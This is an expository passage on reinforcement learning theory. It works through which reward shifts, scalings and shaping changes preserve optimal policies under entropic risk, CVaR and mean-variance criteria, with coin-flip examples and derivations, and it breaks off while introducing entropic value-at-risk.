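# Which changes to reward leave the optimal policy unchanged under entropic, CVaR and mean-variance criteria

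## What does it mean for a reward change to be harmless when returns are random?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Its designers often change these rewards, for example by multiplying them all by ten, subtracting a constant, or adding a bonus for moving towards a goal. Such a change is harmless if the agent's best way of acting stays the same. Most of the theory on harmless changes concerns agents that maximise their average total reward. Fewer changes are harmless for an agent that also cares about risk, meaning how widely its total reward varies between attempts and how bad the bad attempts are. Which changes are harmless then depends on how the agent measures risk.

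### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. One complete run of states and actions is a trajectory. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

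G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only 0.35 to the return. Tasks that are sure to end can also use γ = 1, which makes the return a plain sum.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind depends only on the current state. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, also define history-dependent policies, which depend on all the states and actions so far. Risk makes this wider class necessary, because an agent that wants to avoid a poor total may have reason to act differently in the same state after a lucky start than after an unlucky one. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes optimal policies for risk objectives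 as usually dependent on the reward accumulated so far. For discounted tasks with objectives based on the worst outcomes, *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) lists several earlier works showing that the optimal policies depend on history. The history in Benyamine and colleagues' definition contains states and actions but no rewards, so a reward change doesn't affect which policies are available, only how they compare.

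Even under a fixed policy, the return is random, because the starting state, the transitions and the policy itself may all involve chance. The policy's return distribution consists of the possible returns and their probabilities.

Changing rewards can make learning faster and more stable. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) subtracted a running estimate of the average reward from every reward in tasks that never end. On a queue-management task with γ = 0.999, the values that a standard algorithm learned had a magnitude of about 1,434 without the subtraction and 0.51 with it, and the algorithm no longer did worse as γ approached 1. Reward changes also matter in reward learning, where an algorithm infers the reward function from someone's behaviour or preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability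 in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data may fit many reward functions equally well. The algorithm then recovers the true reward only up to some set of changes, and whoever uses the result needs to know that those changes are harmless.

### Three ways to score a random return

A criterion ρ turns the return distribution under a policy into one number, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest number. The ordinary criterion is the expected return, E[G]. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, lists the common risk-averse alternatives in a form where higher is better:

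- Entropic risk: −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)], with β above zero.
- Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR): the mean of the worst fraction α of returns, with α between 0 and 1.
- Mean-variance: E[G] − λ Var[G], with λ above zero.

In entropic risk, the term exp(−βG) is large when the return G is low, so poor returns dominate the average. The logarithm and the factor −1/β then convert the average back to the units of the return, so a certain return of 5 scores exactly 5. For small β, the criterion is approximately E[G] − (β/2) Var[G] (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*), which is a mean-variance criterion that penalizes variance more as β grows.

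CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, measured by probability. This tail ends at the value-at-risk (VaR), the α-quantile of the return, which is the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least α. At α = 1, CVaR equals the expected return, and as α falls to zero, it approaches the worst possible return. If an outcome at VaR has more probability than is needed to fill the fraction α, CVaR counts only the part needed. Farhi quotes a formula from the finance literature that accounts for this: CVaR is the maximum, over all numbers b, of b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)].

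Mean-variance is the easiest to read, though variance counts a surprisingly good return as a deviation just as it does a bad one.

Sign conventions vary across the literature. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write CVaR as a risk, which is the negative of the quantity in the list. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, use the same entropic formula as the list and note that authors do not agree on the sign of β. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, a negative β makes the agent cautious.

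All of these criteria depend only on the return distribution, a property that Benyamine and colleagues call law invariance. Two policies with the same return distribution therefore get the same score, however differently they act. In the form given here, the criteria are also static, meaning that the agent applies ρ once, to the whole return. A nested criterion applies ρ at every step, to the reward plus the value of the next state. Mortensen and Talebi regard the choice between static and nested criteria as a separate modelling decision.

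### A certain 1 or a coin flip

The criteria can favour different actions even in a task with a single decision. In this example, the agent chooses between a certain return of 1 and a fair coin flip that returns 0 or 3. The flip has an expected return of 1.5, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses it. A risk-averse agent may prefer the certain return, and elementary algebra gives the level of risk aversion at which its choice changes.

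| Criterion | Score of the certain return | Score of the coin flip | The certain return wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1 | 1.5 | never |
| Entropic risk | 1 | −(1/β) log[(1 + exp(−3β))/2] | β > 0.481 |
| CVaR | 1 | 0 if α ≤ 1/2, otherwise 3 − 3/(2α) | α < 3/4 |
| Mean-variance | 1 | 1.5 − 2.25λ | λ > 2/9 |

The mean-variance row follows because both outcomes lie 1.5 from the mean, so the variance is 2.25. For CVaR at α = 3/4, the worst three quarters of the distribution include the full 0.5 probability that the coin pays 0 and 0.25 of the probability that it pays 3. Their mean is (0.25 × 3)/0.75 = 1, so the agent is indifferent between the two actions. For entropic risk, write x = exp(−β). The two actions tie when (1 + x³)/2 = x, which factors as (x − 1)(x² + x − 1) = 0. The root with β > 0 is x = 0.618, or β = 0.481.

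If the agent chooses the coin flip with probability p, its score under each of these criteria is a convex function of p (linear for expected return), so randomising never beats the better of the two actions, and it is enough to compare those. The flip scores 0.645 under the entropic criterion with β = 1, 0 under CVaR with α = 1/2 and 0.375 under mean-variance with λ = 1/2, so an agent using any of the three takes the certain 1.

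### The same optimum or the same ranking

A "harmless" reward change can be one that preserves the set of optimal policies or, more strongly, one that preserves the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate characterize both for expected return. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other through positive scaling, potential-based shaping (adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state) and changes that keep the mean reward of every action in every state. A larger family of changes preserves only the optimal policies, such as lowering the reward of a suboptimal action by any amount.

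The difference matters more when the criterion is sensitive to risk. Suppose the agent in the example has a third action with a certain return of 0, and a reward change raises that return to 1.2. Under expected return, the coin flip is still the best action, at 1.5, and only the order of the other two actions has changed. But the CVaR agent with α = 1/2 values the flip at 0, so its best action switches from the certain 1 to the certain 1.2. The change preserves the optimal policy under expected return but not under CVaR, because it reorders actions that the expected-return agent would never take.

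Skalse and colleagues give a practical reason to preserve the whole ranking of policies: real learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, and the order of the other good policies then determines what the agent does. For an operation meant to be safe in every task, preserving the optimum everywhere is also equivalent to preserving the ranking everywhere. If an operation on returns, such as doubling them, reverses the order in which a criterion ranks two return distributions, then a one-decision task that offers only those two has a different optimum after the operation. In a particular task, the optimum may still survive a change that is unsafe in general, because the best policy is better by a wide margin.

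For static risk criteria, the workable definition of an optimal policy is one with the highest ρ(G) as calculated from the start. For expected return, Skalse and Abate call a policy optimal when it takes a best action in every state, including states it never visits. That definition does not carry over because, as Mortensen and Talebi note, static risk criteria can produce plans that are inconsistent over time. If the agent recalculates halfway through, it may get a different plan from the one it began with.

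### A test in two steps

A static criterion depends on rewards only through the return. To tell whether a reward change is harmless, we can first work out how it changes the return of each trajectory, then check whether the criterion, with its risk parameter held fixed, ranks the new returns in the same order as the old ones.

Let G′ be the return after the change. If G′ = G on every trajectory, every policy keeps the same return distribution, so the change is harmless under any criterion. If G′ = kG + c, with the same positive k and the same c for every trajectory, whether the change is harmless depends on the criterion. Adding c (a shift) is harmless for any criterion with the translation property, ρ(G + c) = ρ(G) + c, since every policy's score moves by the same amount. Multiplying by k (scaling) is harmless for any criterion with positive homogeneity, ρ(kG) = kρ(G). Expected return has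 both properties, so people who work only with expected return rarely need to check whether a shift or scaling is harmless.

Neither property helps when a new reward changes the returns of different trajectories by different amounts, so one has to compare the new return distributions directly. For example, next-state averaging replaces a reward that depends on the next state with its mean. This leaves every policy's expected return the same but can change the spread of returns.

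Skalse and colleagues identified which reward changes preserve the returns of trajectories, without assuming any risk criterion. Apart from changes to transitions the agent can never reach, only potential-based shaping with zero potential in every starting state leaves all returns the same. If we also allow scaling and let the potential take any single value shared by all starting states, we get exactly the changes that turn each return G into kG + c, with k positive.

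### When a constant per step is not a shift

Scaling passes the trajectory question without trouble: multiply every reward by k and every return is k times what it was, however long the episode. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step looks just as simple, but a trajectory of N steps gains

c(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ),

or cN when γ = 1. This is the same for all trajectories only if all of them have the same length. Tasks with a fixed number of steps meet the condition. So do tasks that never end, where the gain is c/(1 − γ). In a task whose length depends on what the agent does, a constant per step is a payment for time, and it can change the optimum even for expected return.

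Suppose γ = 1 and an agent can choose between two routes. The short route ends after one step with a reward of 2. The long route takes three steps and gives a reward of 3 only at the last, so it is better. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the short route better, because it then returns 1 and the long one returns 0. More generally, adding a constant c to every reward gives returns of 2 + c and 3 + 3c, so the short route is better when c < −1/2. Discounting does not prevent the switch, which happens at about c = −0.25 when γ = 0.9.

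Naik and colleagues recommend centering rewards in tasks that never end, but warn against it in episodic ones. In a gridworld that gives −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, centering turns every reward into zero, so wandering forever becomes as good as walking straight to the goal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, raise the −1 to +1 in a similar grid, and every optimal policy then avoids the goal. They came to the problem through reward learning. When people compare stretches of behaviour of equal length and the learning algorithm assumes that they judge by total reward, a constant added to every step cancels out of each comparison, so the data cannot determine it. The learned reward then contains an arbitrary constant, which affects what the agent does in a task of variable length. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of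 diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes a pair based on the same effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave early, and it should stay if all rewards are +1 and leave if they are all −1.

Under a risk-sensitive criterion, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the optimal policy even when the average length of an episode is the same under every policy. The following example is a derivation, with γ = 1. A steady policy always takes two steps and collects 2 in total. An erratic policy takes one step or three, with equal probability, and collects 2.1 either way. Both returns are certain, so every criterion favours the erratic policy. Now subtract 1 per step. The steady policy returns 0, and the erratic policy returns 1.1 or −0.9. The erratic policy's mean return is still 0.1 higher, so the expected-return agent still chooses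 it. The risk-sensitive agents from the coin-flip example now choose the steady policy, because entropic risk with β = 1 scores the erratic policy at −0.33, mean-variance with λ = 1/2 at −0.4, and CVaR with α = 1/2 at −0.9. The erratic policy's return now varies with the length of the episode, which had no effect on it before the change.

One fix is to make all episodes the same length. Knox and colleagues report that researchers who learn rewards from preferences commonly make every task run for a fixed number of steps, and suspect that this problem is part of the reason. With discounting, episodes can still vary in length if we add c to the reward at every step and a further γc/(1 − γ) on the step that ends the episode. The extra term is the discounted value of receiving c at every later step forever. Every trajectory's return then rises by exactly c/(1 − γ), so the change is a true shift.

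## Which shifts and scalings does entropic risk tolerate?

Entropic risk tolerates any shift. But multiplying every reward by k has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying β by k, so in general it leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the designer also divides β by k.

### Adding a constant to the return

The exponential of a sum is a product, so a constant c can move out of the expectation:

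ρ_β(G + c) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−β(G + c))]

= −(1/β) log( exp(−βc) · E[exp(−βG)] )

= c − (1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

= ρ_β(G) + c.

Entropic risk therefore has the translation property. In economic terms, the agent's risk aversion does not depend on its wealth. Entropic risk comes from the utility function u(x) = (1 − exp(−βx))/β. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz measure a utility function's risk aversion at wealth x by −u″(x)/u′(x), which here equals β at every x, so an agent with wealth 10 judges a gamble the same way as an agent with wealth 0.

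The added amount N can be random, as long as it is independent of G and has the same distribution under every policy. Then E[exp(−β(G + N))] = E[exp(−βG)] · E[exp(−βN)], so every policy's score changes by the same amount, ρ_β(N). In the running example, adding +10 or −10 to both options on an unrelated fair coin flip lowers both scores by 9.307 at β = 1.

### Multiplying the rewards

For a positive constant k,

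ρ_β(kG) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βkG)]

= k · (−1/(kβ)) log E[exp(−(kβ)G)]

= kρ_{kβ}(G).

Entropic risk satisfies ρ_β(kG) = kρ_{kβ}(G) for k > 0, a property that *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) calls positive quasi-homogeneity. The factor k in front multiplies every policy's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the change in subscript from β to kβ can. An agent with risk parameter β ranks policies under the scaled rewards as an agent with parameter kβ ranks them under the original rewards. Replacing β by β/k restores the original ranking, because ρ_{β/k}(kG) = kρ_β(G).

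So β is measured in inverse units of reward. Hau and colleagues give the example of a decision-maker whose preferred outcome changes when the same profits are expressed in cents instead of dollars. An agent with β = 1 in dollars needs β = 0.01 in cents to keep its preferences.

The small-β approximation shows where the extra factor comes from. Scaling multiplies the mean by k but the variance by k²:

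ρ_β(kG) ≈ kE[G] − (β/2)k² Var[G] = k( E[G] − (kβ/2) Var[G] ).

Relative to the mean, the variance penalty is now k times as heavy.

In the running example (a certain 1 or a fair coin flip for 0 or 3), dividing the rewards by 10 reverses the choice at β = 1:

| Change to the rewards | β | Certain option | Coin flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.645 | Certain |
| Add 10 | 1 | 11 | 10.645 | Certain |
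| Divide by 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.139 | Flip |
| Divide by 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.064 | Certain |

Dividing the rewards by 10 is equivalent to lowering β from 1 to 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.481.

In discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, if the rewards are scaled down far enough, some policy maximises both expected return and entropic risk. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that ρ_β(kG)/k tends to E[G] as k goes to zero. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, prove the stronger result that, in these tasks, a single policy is optimal at zero and for every risk parameter in some interval next to it. Very large rewards make the agent compare policies by their worst possible returns.

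Between these extremes the optimum can change more than once. Take two options, A and B, in a task with one decision. A pays 2 with probability 14/15 and 0 otherwise. B pays 3 with probability 8/15 and 1 otherwise. With x = exp(−β), E[exp(−βG)] for A minus the same quantity for B is (8/15)(1 − x)(x − 1/2)(x − 1/4). A is optimal when this difference is negative, which happens only for β between 0.693 and 1.386. At β = 1, A scores 1.645 and B scores 1.618. Halving the rewards makes B optimal, 0.911 to 0.892, and so does doubling them, 2.741 to 2.480. B is better at low β because it has the higher mean. A is better at moderate β because it has the smaller variance. At high β the worst outcome dominates, and A's is worse than B's. A designer who rescales rewards without adjusting β therefore can't assume that the agent's behaviour will move in a particular direction.

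Scaling the reward does not change the optimal policy if every policy's return is certain, or if one policy is best at every β, for example because it is at least as likely as any other policy to exceed any given return.

### Risk aversion fades under discounting

Discounting is itself a scaling, by γᵗ for a reward r that arrives t steps from now. By the scaling identity,

ρ_β(γᵗr) = γᵗρ_{γᵗβ}(r).

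The agent evaluates a risk t steps ahead with the effective risk parameter γᵗβ. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, this parameter is 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty.

Hau and colleagues turn this into a procedure for computing the optimal policy. Entropic risk has a convenient property that expected return also has: the agent can score the return given the next state, then score those scores, and get the right answer. (With expected return, exponential utilities are essentially the only ones that permit this kind of step-by-step optimisation.) Discounting gets in the way because the factor γ cannot move outside the criterion unless β changes too. Hau and colleagues therefore define the value of state s at step t with the risk parameter βγᵗ:

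v_t(s) = max over a of ρ_{βγᵗ}( r(s, a) + γv_{t+1}(s′) ).

An agent with a fixed horizon solves the problem backwards from the last step. In an equivalent recursion, the risk parameter θ becomes γθ at the next step. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) traces this recursion to a 1987 paper by Chung and Sobel.

Since the parameter depends on t, the best action in a state can also depend on t. Jaquette showed in 1976, in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, that optimal policies under exponential utility need not be stationary, meaning that they need not use the same rule at every step. In the running example, suppose the agent chooses between a certain 1 and the flip at every step forever, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The flips are independent, so the score is the sum of the scores of the individual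 steps, and the agent should flip as soon as 0.9ᵗ is below 0.481, which first happens at t = 7. The optimal policy takes the certain 1 seven times and flips ever after, for a score of 11.10. Always taking the certain 1 scores 10, and always flipping scores 9.95. As in the single decision, randomising between the two does not help.

Scaling the rewards in this task changes when the agent switches. Multiplying every reward by 10 delays the switch until step 29, while dividing by 10 makes the agent flip from the start. In general, multiplying the rewards by k delays the switch by about log k / log(1/γ) steps.

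Bäuerle and colleagues prove that a finite discounted task always has an optimal policy that becomes stationary after some number of steps, whatever the discount factor and risk parameter. Because the risk parameter falls over time, the algorithm of Hau and colleagues plans with it for T steps and follows a risk-neutral policy afterwards. The loss is at most βγ²ᵀΔ²/8, where Δ is the range of possible returns. In the repeated coin-flip task, Δ is 30, so planning 50 steps ahead loses at most 0.003. Hau and colleagues warn that shrinking the rewards does not reduce the relative error, even though the bound grows with the square of Δ, because the designer must raise β to keep the same optimal policies.

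Keeping the risk parameter constant, rather than letting it fall over time, can lead to a worse policy. Hau and colleagues tested this on five small tasks of 100 steps, using entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a criterion they optimise by solving entropic problems at many values of β. On a river-swimming task, their method scored 303 with a falling risk parameter and 217 with a constant one. On a machine-replacement task the scores were −6.73 and −10.00, but on one of two inventory problems they were nearly equal, at 189 and 188.

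It may not be desirable for risk aversion to fade under discounting. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) argues that discounted expected utility is a limited way to represent someone who cares about risk, and favours applying a risk measure at every step. The fading also makes the plan depend on when the agent started. If the agent in the repeated task recalculates at step 7 with β = 1, it takes the certain 1 again, contrary to its plan. To follow the plan, it has to carry the reduced parameter forward. Without discounting, this problem doesn't arise, because β is the same at every step. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* notes that the undiscounted criterion has a policy that is optimal for every subproblem, and *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) shows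 that a stationary policy can optimise the undiscounted total reward.

### Learning one rule for all steps

A policy that changes with time is awkward for learning algorithms, which usually estimate one value for each state and action. In 1975 Porteus proposed a recursion that keeps the risk parameter fixed at every step. This recursion is a form of the nested entropic criterion, which *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) and Mortensen and Talebi also study. In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) built two algorithms, similar to standard Q-learning, that learn the recursion's solution from experience.

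The first version of that paper contained a theorem that the learned policy is also the best stationary policy for the static criterion. Naskar and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote that paper, now report that this does not hold in general, because the static and step-by-step criteria can rank stationary policies differently. In the repeated coin flip with β = 0.9, always flipping scores 10.34 under the static criterion and always taking the certain 1 scores 10. An agent that applies β = 0.9 afresh at every step values each flip at 0.70, so it prefers the certain 1.

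Naskar and colleagues also bound the difference between the two optimal values. For tasks with non-negative rewards that are sure to end under every stationary policy, the difference is at most K(1 − γ), where K is a bound on the expected number of steps to the end. The difference is in the average exponential, which lies between 0 and 1 when rewards are non-negative, so the bound is informative only when episodes are short compared with 1/(1 − γ), for instance well under 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

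The fixed-parameter recursion follows the same scaling rule as the static criterion. Naskar and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −30 for a fall. At θ = 0.0001, one of the two algorithms behaved like a risk-neutral learner and took the short route along the edge, while at θ = 10 both kept further away. Dividing the rewards by 100,000 at θ = 10 gives the same problem as using the original rewards at θ = 0.0001, so the short route would then be optimal for the agent with θ = 10.

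### Why people want to rescale

The exponentials in entropic risk can cause numerical problems. Neural networks usually run in single precision, where numbers above about exp(88) overflow and numbers below about exp(−104) round to zero. At β = 1, the exponential therefore overflows for a return of −100 and rounds to zero for a return of 110.

In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained a network to predict the exponentiated return on CartPole, a simple balancing task, with β of size 0.1 and 1 in both the risk-averse and risk-seeking directions. The predictions and gradients were almost zero in the risk-averse runs and orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary value network in the risk-seeking runs. Training produced an optimal policy in only one of the four settings.

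Dividing the rewards by a large number would stop the overflow, but it would also reduce the agent's risk aversion. A safer remedy uses the translation property. If m is the lowest return in a batch, then

ρ_β(G) = m + ρ_β(G − m),

and none of the exponents on the right is positive. For returns of 1,000 and 1,003 with equal probability, the exponentials of −1,000 and −1,003 are too small for the computer, but after subtracting 1,000 the calculation is the familiar coin flip and the score is 1,000.645.

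Granados and Pacheco's remedy is similar. Their network predicts the logarithm of the exponentiated return, and they subtract a constant from the exponents in each batch of gradients. This changes the size of the update but not the rewards or β. They also clip the exponents, which in their robot experiments limits the largest leading factor in a gradient to exp(5), or about 148, times the smallest. Clipping biases learning because it reduces the weight of the most extreme samples. With these changes, agents learned optimal policies in all four CartPole settings.

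Subtracting a constant doesn't remove the noise from rare bad outcomes. In an example by Thoppe and colleagues, a risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 forever. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, that rare outcome accounts for 99.6% of the average of the exponentials, yet a sample of 50 transitions misses it 61% of the time. The algorithm needs many samples because the criterion gives the rare outcome so much weight. Dividing the rewards by 100 makes the estimate much less noisy, but it also makes the risky action optimal. For the nested criterion with rewards between 0 and 1, Mortensen and Talebi prove that the number of samples must grow exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ) in the worst case. This ratio is |β| times the largest possible return, so rescaling the rewards and correcting β leaves it unchanged.

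### Choosing β

Because β depends on the unit of reward, a value that works in one task is a poor guide to what will work in another. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, tried values from 0.01 to 1,000 in a simulated badminton task and noted that their method requires scheduling the risk parameter by hand. Granados and Pacheco used a β of magnitude 1 on a pendulum task, but chose among 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.05 for three simulated robots. They list the need to tune β for each task as a limitation.

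Expressing the penalty in units of reward makes such values of β easier to judge. In two of the robot tasks, entering a certain region adds random noise to the reward, with a standard deviation of 10. For normally distributed noise, the entropic penalty is exactly (β/2) times the variance, which is 2.5 units of reward per step in the region at β = 0.05 and 0.125 at β = 0.0025. If a designer divides all rewards by 10 and leaves β at 0.05, the penalty falls to 0.025, or 0.25 in the old units.

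### Running reward normalisation

Many training programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, σ, to keep them at a similar scale. For an entropic agent, the effective risk parameter in the original units is then β/σ. If σ grows tenfold as the agent explores, its risk aversion falls to a tenth, even though β stays the same.

The agent's own choices also affect σ, so agents with the same task, β and normalisation rule can learn different policies depending on how training began. The following derivation uses the single coin-flip decision with β = 0.6, for which the certain 1 is optimal without normalisation. Suppose the agent explores by taking, one time in ten, the option it does not prefer. If it starts out preferring the certain 1, the standard deviation of its rewards is 0.50 and its effective parameter is 1.21, so it goes on preferring the certain 1. If it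 starts out preferring the flip, the standard deviation is 1.43 and the effective parameter is 0.42, which is below the threshold of 0.481, so it goes on flipping.

The designer can prevent this by setting β to its original value times the current σ whenever the program updates σ, which keeps the effective parameter at its original value. Value estimates learned under the old scale also need converting. It is simpler to estimate σ once from a trial run, fix it, and multiply β by it before training starts.

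## Which changes do CVaR and other coherent measures tolerate?

CVaR tolerates every shift and every positive scaling, and the designer doesn't have to adjust α because, unlike β, it is a probability and has no units.

### The axioms of coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of financial risk ought to have, and called any measure with all four coherent. Two of them are the translation property and positive homogeneity. For returns, where higher is better, the other two are:

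- Monotonicity: if G is at least as high as H in every outcome, then ρ(G) ≥ ρ(H).

- Superadditivity: ρ(G + H) ≥ ρ(G) + ρ(H), so holding two gambles together never scores worse than the sum of their separate scores. This is the sense in which a coherent measure rewards diversification.

A coherent measure therefore tolerates shifts and scalings by definition. Benyamine and colleagues list CVaR as coherent, but not entropic risk, which lacks positive homogeneity, or VaR, which lacks superadditivity. For example, suppose two independent gambles each pay 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise. At α = 1/2, each gamble has a VaR of 1. Their sum also has a VaR of 1, but superadditivity requires at least 2. VaR still tolerates shifts and scalings because it has the other three properties of a coherent measure.

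### Shifting and scaling under CVaR

The proof for CVaR uses the formula that Farhi quotes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) published it in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* for losses with continuous distributions, and later showed, in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), that CVaR is also coherent for discrete distributions such as the coin flip. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, give the version for returns:

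CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − G)₊] },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number η acts as a threshold, and the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it, magnified by 1/α. The maximum occurs at η = VaR_α(G).

Now replace G by kG + c, with k positive. Every number η can be written as kb + c for some b, so we can maximise over b instead:

CVaR_α(kG + c) = max over b of { kb + c − (1/α) E[(kb + c − kG − c)₊] }

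= max over b of { c + k( b − (1/α) E[(b − G)₊] ) }

= k CVaR_α(G) + c.

The second line uses (kx)₊ = k(x)₊ for k > 0. The best threshold changes from VaR to k·VaR + c, and α does not change.

In the running example at α = 1/2, the certain option scores 1 and the coin flip scores 0. After scaling by k > 0 and shifting by c, they score k + c and c, so the certain option is still better. Dividing the rewards by 10 made the entropic agent with β = 1 switch to the flip, but the CVaR agent keeps the certain option, which now scores 0.1 against 0. Reward normalisation also leaves the CVaR agent's optimal policy unchanged, whatever the value of σ, if the same σ applies to a whole trajectory. If σ changes partway through, early and late rewards are multiplied by different factors, so the change is no longer a scaling of the return.

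Scaling can still affect how the agent learns. The standard CVaR policy gradient is an average over the worst fraction α of sampled trajectories. Each trajectory contributes the amount by which its return falls short of VaR, multiplied by a term that depends only on the policy. A shift moves the returns and VaR equally, so the gradient doesn't change. But scaling by k multiplies the gradient by k, so a learner with a fixed step size takes steps k times as large.

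A designer must also convert any other quantity in the objective that has units of reward. In a portfolio example, Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise the CVaR of losses subject to an expected monthly return of at least 0.011. If they had expressed returns in percentages, they would have had to change the requirement to 1.1, because 0.011 would have admitted portfolios with a hundredth of the intended minimum return.

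### CVaR doesn't tolerate independent noise

Adding the same independent noise to every option can change the optimal choice under CVaR, but not under entropic risk. Suppose one option returns 1 for certain and the other returns 0 or 3 with equal probability. With α = 1/2, CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes, so the certain option is better, with a CVaR of 1 against 0. If an unrelated fair coin flip then adds +10 or −10 to whichever option is chosen, the first option returns −9 or 11 and has a CVaR of −9. The second returns −10, −7, 10 or 13 with equal probability and has a CVaR of −8.5, so it is now better.

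Before the change, the worst half of the flip's outcomes contained the runs where it gave 0. Afterwards, the worst half for either option contains the runs where the noise was −10, and within those runs the agent compares plain averages, 1.5 for the flip and 1 for the certain option. The noise has made the agent act as if it were risk-neutral. So for a CVaR agent, a random bonus is not equivalent to a constant shift, even if it is independent of everything the agent does.

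### Averages of quantiles

The same argument covers a much larger family of criteria. Write q_u(G) for the u-quantile of the return, which is VaR at level u. Since adding c or multiplying by a positive k doesn't change the order of the outcomes,

q_u(kG + c) = k q_u(G) + c.

A distortion measure is a weighted average of these quantiles, whose weights add up to one. The weights depend on the level u and not on the size of the return, so the average also changes from ρ(G) to kρ(G) + c. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) derives both properties this way. VaR puts all the weight on a single quantile, and CVaR spreads it evenly over the levels from 0 to α.

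*Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) uses spectral measures, which never give a better outcome more weight than a worse one. Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, such as half the expected return plus half the CVaR at α = 1/2. This mixture gives the coin flip 0.75 and the certain option 1. Multiplying the rewards by 10 and subtracting 20 changes the scores to −12.5 and −10, so the certain option still scores higher.

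Bäuerle and Glauner note that a distortion measure has the diversification property exactly when it gives more weight to worse outcomes in this way. Distortion measures that give more weight to good outcomes are not coherent and describe a risk-seeking agent, but they still tolerate shifts and scalings.

In practice, a learner estimates these scores from N sampled returns, for example by sorting them from worst to best and taking a weighted sum with fixed weights. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* proves that such an estimate is itself coherent for every N, provided the weights never increase from worse returns to better ones. Shifting or scaling the returns therefore leaves the estimated ranking of policies unchanged, even when the estimates are poor, as long as the samples are the same.

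Some coherent measures are not a single average of quantiles, but every coherent measure that depends only on the return distribution is the worst case over some set of mixtures of CVaRs. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) cites this result, called the Kusuoka representation. If the value of every mixture in the set changes from x to kx + c, the lowest value changes the same way.

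### Worst-case expectations

There is another way to see why the scale of the rewards doesn't matter under coherent measures. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that a coherent measure is the lowest expected return over a set of alternative probability distributions, called the risk envelope. One can imagine an adversary who picks the distribution from this set that hurts the agent most.

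For CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 1/2, it can double the chance that the coin pays 0, making that outcome certain and the flip's score 0. At α = 3/4, it can raise that chance only to 2/3, so the flip scores 1 and ties with the certain option, as found earlier. The adversary's set contains only probabilities, so changing the units of reward does not affect it.

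Entropic risk also has an adversary, but one that pays for its changes instead of facing a limit:

ρ_β(G) = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/β) D(Q, P) }.

Here P is the true distribution, Q is the adversary's, and D is the relative entropy, which measures how far Q is from P. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the harm the adversary can do ten times as large, while the penalty for doing it stays the same. The adversary then moves Q further from P, and the agent becomes more cautious.

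### Building a coherent measure from entropic risk

If a limit replaces the price, the result is a coherent measure. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) introduced this measure, called EVaR, by way of the Chernoff inequality. For every β above zero, the inequality bounds the probability of a low return:

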